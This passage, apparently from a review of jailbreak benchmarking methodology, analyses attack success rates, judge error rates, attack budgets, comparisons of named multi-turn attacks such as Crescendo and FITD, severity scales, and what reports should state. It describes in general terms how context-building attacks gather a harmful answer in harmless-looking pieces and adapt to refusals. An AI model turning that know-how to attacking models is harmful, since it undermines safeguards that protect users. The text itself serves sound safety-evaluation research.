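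| History kept | the whole conversation | all earlier messages and replies |

The gap between the first two conditions would measure the value of rewording the request and learning from refusals, while the gap between the last two would measure how the conversation history affects the model. Tests that compare single prompts with conversations mix these two effects, and often give the two methods different numbers of tries.

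The attacker has to know when the model's history is erased, or it will write messages that refer to answers the model no longer has. The attackers in the two conditions will then write different messages, so it would be worth adding a version that replays the same messages with and without the history. The judge should read the replies to a base request both one at a time and together. Otherwise it could miss an attacker that collects a harmful answer in harmless-looking pieces, as some context-building attacks do.

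The test would also need nearly 400 requests per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between an ASR of 40% and one of 50%. HarmBench's 400 text-only behaviours would be just enough, and using the same requests in every condition would make the comparison more precise. Jordan's results are a good reason to include models from several developers, because an average over them could hide large effects in opposite directions.

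Researchers should report the success rate after each call, up to the limit. An attacker that builds context gains little from the first few turns, so it may well trail resampling at five calls and overtake it by 20. If the success rate after each call is about the same whether the conversation history is kept or erased, the target model's memory of the conversation gave the attacker no advantage, and any lead over resampling came from better messages.

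## Do differences in success rate reflect the attack, the judge or the budget?

Equal budgets and a shared judge would also help settle a more common dispute over whether a new attack or defence is better than the old ones. Researchers usually support such a claim with the difference between two ASRs. That difference may come from the attack or defence itself, but it may also arise because one test allowed more tries or used a more lenient judge.

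### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate (ASR) to the survival rate in a medical trial. The survival rate describes the patients who took part, but doctors use it to estimate how future patients will do. Similarly, an ASR describes the attacks that researchers ran, and they use it to estimate α, the probability that attacks of this kind succeed.

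α has a definite value only once somebody has specified a threat model. In this framework, a threat model has three parts:

- the success criteria, which are the rule an ideal judge would use to decide whether a reply is harmful;
- a distribution of goals, which covers the harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each one;
- the conditions, which include the attacker's access, knowledge and budget.

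An experiment approximates the ideal judge with a real one, and the distribution of goals with a list of base requests. Both approximations are likely to be imperfect.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR estimates its own probability accurately (measurement validity). A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, so a study can report narrow intervals and still meet neither requirement.

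Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates measure different things, much like three-year survival on one drug and two-year survival on another. The new method drew 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older method drew a single reply. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better. A fairer comparison could have used 392 of the 500 versions of the attack that the older method produced along the way.

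An attack success rate can be misleading because of the requests used to measure it. Chu and colleagues reported a rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities, which OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The models may therefore have been following the policy most of the time.

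### How judge errors change a success rate

A judge's accuracy depends on two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags as harmful, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose each attack gets one reply and a share α of the replies are really harmful. The judge correctly flags TPR·α of all replies. The other 1 − α are harmless, and it wrongly flags FPR·(1 − α). Adding the two gives

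expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems. The TPRs and FPRs below follow from the accuracy and ASR in their example:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really harmful (α) | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

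For system A, the sum is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for system B it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. System A looks 14 points safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. Readers could not detect this from the judge's overall accuracy alone, because it is the same for both systems.

If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for both systems, the expected difference in ASR is (TPR − FPR) × (α₁ − α₂). The judge makes the gap look smaller, but any judge that is better than chance keeps the systems in the right order. With system A's rates, a real difference of 20 points would appear as 12. Using the same judge for both systems is therefore enough to rank them only if it has the same error rates on both.

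There is evidence that judges often make more errors on some models, and perhaps on some attacks, than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges frequently mistook a harmless way Claude 2.1 responded for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Mei and colleagues found that common judges count some confused, made-up answers as successes. Attacks that add nonsense text to a prompt may produce more of these answers than attacks in ordinary language, which would inflate their success rates.

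False positives matter most when successes are rare. Suppose a defence lowers the real success rate from 3% to 1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The measured success rate falls from 4.6% to 2.9%, a drop of 38% when the real drop is two-thirds. More than two-thirds of the replies still counted as successes are harmless.

If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, even a perfectly safe model would have a 1% attack success rate. The best current models have rates close to that. For example, Gray Swan reports 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse. Comparing the strongest models therefore requires either an extremely accurate judge or people who confirm each success.

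Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them by solving the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 0.5 for both systems in the example. But it requires separate error rates for each system, which jailbreak studies rarely measure, according to Chouldechova and colleagues.

### Five attacks under the same conditions

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a controlled test of how much budgets and judges affect success rates. They ran five published attacks (CoA, FITD, XTeaming, Crescendo and ActorBreaker) against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3, using 159 behaviours from HarmBench.

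Each attack first ran with the settings from its own paper, up to 50 exchanges in total with the target model. Then all five ran with the same limits: ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn, and no restarts after a failure. The researchers also scored the attacks twice, once with each attack's own judge and once with a stricter rule that three language-model judges must all agree. The table gives the mean ASR over the four models, calculated from the paper's results.

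| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Equal budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| FITD | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| XTeaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

ActorBreaker's success rate depended heavily on its budget. On GPT-4o, it fell from 64.8% to 30.8% under the common limits, probably because the attack could no longer switch to a new plan when one failed. FITD's larger budget made little difference to its success rate, but a lenient judge inflated it. When all three judges had to agree, FITD's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%.

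With both controls in place, Crescendo rose from fourth to first of the five attacks on GPT-4o, CoA dropped from first to third, and FITD dropped from third to last. Someone using the original papers' figures to choose an attack for a benchmark would probably have picked CoA or FITD, which are much weaker than those figures suggested.

The exact order at the top is less certain. Crescendo led XTeaming by 67.3% to 59.8% on GPT-4o, while XTeaming led by 25.2% to 18.3% on GPT-5. With 159 behaviours, an ASR near 75% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so these leads could be due to chance. Chance could also explain why Crescendo did 5 points better on GPT-4o with the smaller budget.

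The three-judge rule may also make the stricter success rates too low. If each judge independently caught 90% of the harmful replies, all three would agree on only 73% of them. An attack's own judge may also affect when the attack stops. FITD could have ended an episode once its lenient judge marked a reply as harmful, even though another turn or two would have produced a reply that the other judges also marked as harmful. In that case, part of the drop in FITD's success rate comes from stopping too early and not just from generous scoring.

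Comparing attacks at equal budgets doesn't give a single correct answer either. A limit of ten exchanges shows which attack works best within that limit, which is relevant if the provider is likely to notice an attacker quickly. The results with 50 exchanges matter more to a developer worried about patient attackers. Counting exchanges also leaves out the other resources an attack uses, which may be considerable if it uses several models to plan each message.

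### Why some attacks did better

Crescendo and XTeaming are the only two of the five attacks that generate each message after receiving the target model's last reply, and they came first and second on every model under the stricter conditions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these two attacks may make better use of the target's replies. The ranking supports the view that a good benchmark needs a responsive attacker, but five attacks are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

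The researchers then changed one part of Crescendo at a time. Replacing the part that writes the messages with another attack's version lowered the ASR substantially. Changing how the attack revised a refused message, or how it decided when to retry or restart, had a more moderate effect. So message writing matters a lot, but the replacements differed in more than whether they read the replies, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of reading them. The trained attacker mentioned earlier also beat responsive attackers despite planning its whole conversation in advance, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting success to reading replies. A direct test would use one attacker and hide the replies from it half the time.

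Another experiment compared XTeaming, which prepares a pool of different strategies, with Crescendo, which has one fixed strategy and gets different conversations from the randomness of its writing. Over repeated runs, Crescendo's message writer improved faster at first, but the two ended up about equal. A paper that credits a high ASR to its many strategies should therefore check whether rerunning a single strategy would work as well, just as a paper on a new jailbreak should compare it with resampling the plain request.

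Zhang and colleagues also combined the best parts of these two attacks, and the combined attack beat both on 19 of 21 target models. They controlled the budget in that test but used a single judge, although they recommend checking results against several judges.

They describe their framework as a tool for controlled comparison and "not as an absolute measure of model safety". The attackers worked only with text and couldn't see the target model's system prompt or internal workings. The judges were all language models. Different requests, budgets or judges could change the results. Success rates for commercial models may reflect the company's filters as well as the model itself.

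### MultiBreak's lead on the DeepSeek model

The judge-error formula is useful for examining MultiBreak's largest reported gain. With Llama Guard as the judge, MultiBreak's scripts had an ASR@1 of 83.3% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, against 29.3% for MHJ, the best of the older datasets. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the figures were 26.6% and 4.8%. MultiBreak was well ahead of MHJ with both judges, but its lead was 54 points with Llama Guard and 22 with GPT-4o-mini.

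The judges used partly different criteria. Llama Guard classifies content as safe or unsafe, while the GPT judge is instructed to assess whether the reply clearly satisfies the user's request. A reply can be unsafe without being much use to the attacker. The GPT judge must also reject replies that an English speaker couldn't easily recognise as a success, which could affect the DeepSeek model's results because it sometimes switches language mid-answer.

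Song and colleagues had people check a sample of replies to MultiBreak, and the results imply that these raters called at least about 87% of the replies harmful. The GPT judge had a false-positive rate of zero, so it agreed with the raters on every harmless reply, but it agreed with them on only 13.4% of all replies. At most 13.4% of the replies can therefore have been harmless. Llama Guard's reported 60% false-positive rate on the DeepSeek model applies only to harmless replies, so it undermines the 83.3% less than it might seem to.

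The paper's agreement figures are consistent with a sample of 149 replies from each target model. The counts and percentages below are based on that sample size.

| Target model | Raters: harmful | Llama Guard: harmful | GPT judge: harmful | Harmless replies that Llama Guard flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.9% | 79.2% | 3.4% | 9 of 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 79.9% | 9.4% | 5 of 9 |
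| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5% | 66.4% | 19.5% | 1 of 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 58.4% | 66.4% | 8 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 71.8% | 86.6% | 0 of 11 |

The 60% is therefore based on 15 replies, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 84%. Llama Guard also missed 25 of the 134 harmful replies, more than the number of harmless replies it wrongly flagged. It gave a lower success rate than the raters did on all five models, so its mistakes made MultiBreak look less successful overall.

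Correcting the 83.3% with these error rates gives (0.833 − 0.600) / (0.813 − 0.600) = 1.09. A success rate of 109% is impossible, so the error rates are too uncertain for the correction to be useful here.

The comparison with MHJ has a bigger problem, because Llama Guard's error rates must have been different on MHJ than on the MultiBreak sample. According to the formula, an ASR always lies between the judge's false-positive and true-positive rates. With the same error rates, Llama Guard would have flagged at least 60% of the MHJ replies, even if all of them had been harmless, but it flagged 29.3%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since even the low end of the plausible range for the 60% figure, 32%, is above that.

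The raters checked only MultiBreak, so Llama Guard's accuracy on MHJ is unknown. If it had no false positives on MHJ and caught 81% of the harmful replies, as it did on MultiBreak, MHJ's real success rate would be 36%, about 54 points below the 90% that raters found for MultiBreak. If it caught only 40%, still with no false positives, MHJ's real rate would be 73%, and the gap would be 17 points. MultiBreak is probably better than MHJ at jailbreaking this model, but the size of its lead is unverified. Having people rate 150 replies to MHJ would take little work and give an estimate of the gap.

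The GPT judge flagged 3.4% of the DeepSeek model's replies in the human check but 26.6% in the main results. For Llama 3.1, it flagged 19.5% and 63.0%. These differences are far too large to be due to chance if the human check used a random sample. The paper names the judge as GPT-4.1-mini in the human check and GPT-4o-mini in the main results. If both labels are right, the human check did not test how reliable GPT-4o-mini was.

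### Two newer judges

On the DeepSeek model, MultiBreak's ASR was 73.5% and 43.9% with the two newer judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard respectively. Across all four judges, its ASR ranged from 27% to 83%, and with each judge it was higher than that of every older dataset. MultiBreak's lead on this model is therefore fairly well supported, at least if the four judges don't make the same mistakes.

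MultiBreak's lead is less secure on other models. On Llama 3.1, Llama Guard put MultiBreak 19 points ahead, but both newer judges put an older dataset first. The newer judges aren't obviously right, since Llama Guard agreed with the raters on 93% of Llama 3.1's replies to MultiBreak. However, the raters saw no replies to the older datasets.

A newer judge can still be inaccurate. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports an accuracy of 43.6% for the version used here on an internal test that involves several content policies, slightly better than the 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The formula can't use this figure because the test is different from a single yes-or-no verdict on a jailbreak, but the result shows that classifying content under detailed rules is still difficult for these models.

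Agreement between judges also depends on the subject. For the DeepSeek model's replies, Qwen3Guard agreed with the GPT judge 91% of the time on financial theft and economic crime but only 22% of the time on unlicensed legal or governance advice. Since about a quarter of MultiBreak concerns advice, its overall ASR depends a good deal on how the judge classifies replies whose harmfulness is debatable.

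### How serious each success is

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate would count every success equally. A reply with careless investment advice would count as much as one that helps to build a weapon.

The overall attack success rate (ASR) can make a worse defence look better because categories with more scripts count for more. Suppose a model has an ASR of 20% in every category of MultiBreak, where advice makes up 24.8% of the scripts and weapons 7.5%. A new defence halves the rate for advice to 10% but doubles the rate for weapons to 40%. The overall ASR falls slightly, to 19%, so the developer could report an improvement.

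In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale is based on how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

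Anthropic had published a draft of a similar scale earlier in the year, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again. The draft covers jailbreaks for cyberattacks and, according to SecurityBrief UK, runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It rates a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily an attacker could weaponize the jailbreak, and how easy it is to discover. Capability counts as gained only if public tools and sources don't already offer it.

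That last condition would change the meaning of many benchmark results. A reply that repeats a library book could count as a full success in an ASR but would add little or no capability. The condition also means that severity can change over time, because as open models improve, a jailbreak of a closed model may give attackers less that they couldn't get elsewhere.

Both scales rate a jailbreak as a whole, so a benchmark would need some way to apply them to individual replies. Judging the capability gained also takes expertise, and people can disagree about it. AI Frontiers reports that developers often dispute the severity of the jailbreaks researchers send them. A shared scale would give both sides the same terms, but a developer that rated its own failures would still have a reason to rate them low. A simpler first step for benchmarks is to report the ASR separately for each category of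 harm, as *MultiBreak* does for some of its results.

### What a report of an improvement should state

None of this matters much when red teamers only want to find weaknesses. The requirements are stricter when a researcher claims that a defence is safer or an attack stronger than another. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what the study measures, choosing comparable quantities, checking that the requests are really harmful and reporting the judge's errors for each system or method. Zhang and colleagues add that studies should report and control the budget. Together with the problems described in earlier sections, this suggests that a report should state:

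- The threat model, including whether the attacker knows how the defence works.
- The unit of the ASR, and what counts as one success. Gray Swan's "chance of a break within one attempt" is a good example because it fits in a few words and is hard to misread.
- The budget for each side, including the total number of replies from the target model, ideally with a curve of success against that number. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* converts the budget into dollars, which helps when attacks use very different methods.
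- The alternative behind any percentage improvement. This should be the best available one under the same conditions, not an average like the one behind the 69% claim for the four-agent defence.
- The source of the attacks, and whether anyone selected them because they had worked. If so, the report should name the models and judges that took part in the selection and give results for others separately.
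- The judge's exact version and instructions, with error rates from human ratings on both sides of the comparison. Rating 150 random replies from each side would give a margin of about 11 points on the difference between them. That is enough to confirm a lead of 54 points but not one of 3.
- The uncertainty in the difference, calculated in a way that allows for several attacks sharing the same base request or template.
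- The results for each category of harm, and the effect on harmless requests, which Artificial Analysis includes in its index.

Researchers should also publish the verdict on every reply and the code that calculates the ASR from those verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the ASR ambiguously and omit its calculation from their code, and that comparisons often can't be corrected afterwards without detailed records. If the replies are too dangerous to release, a table with the request number, attempt number, turn and each judge's verdict would still let others recalculate the rate with a different unit, budget or judge.
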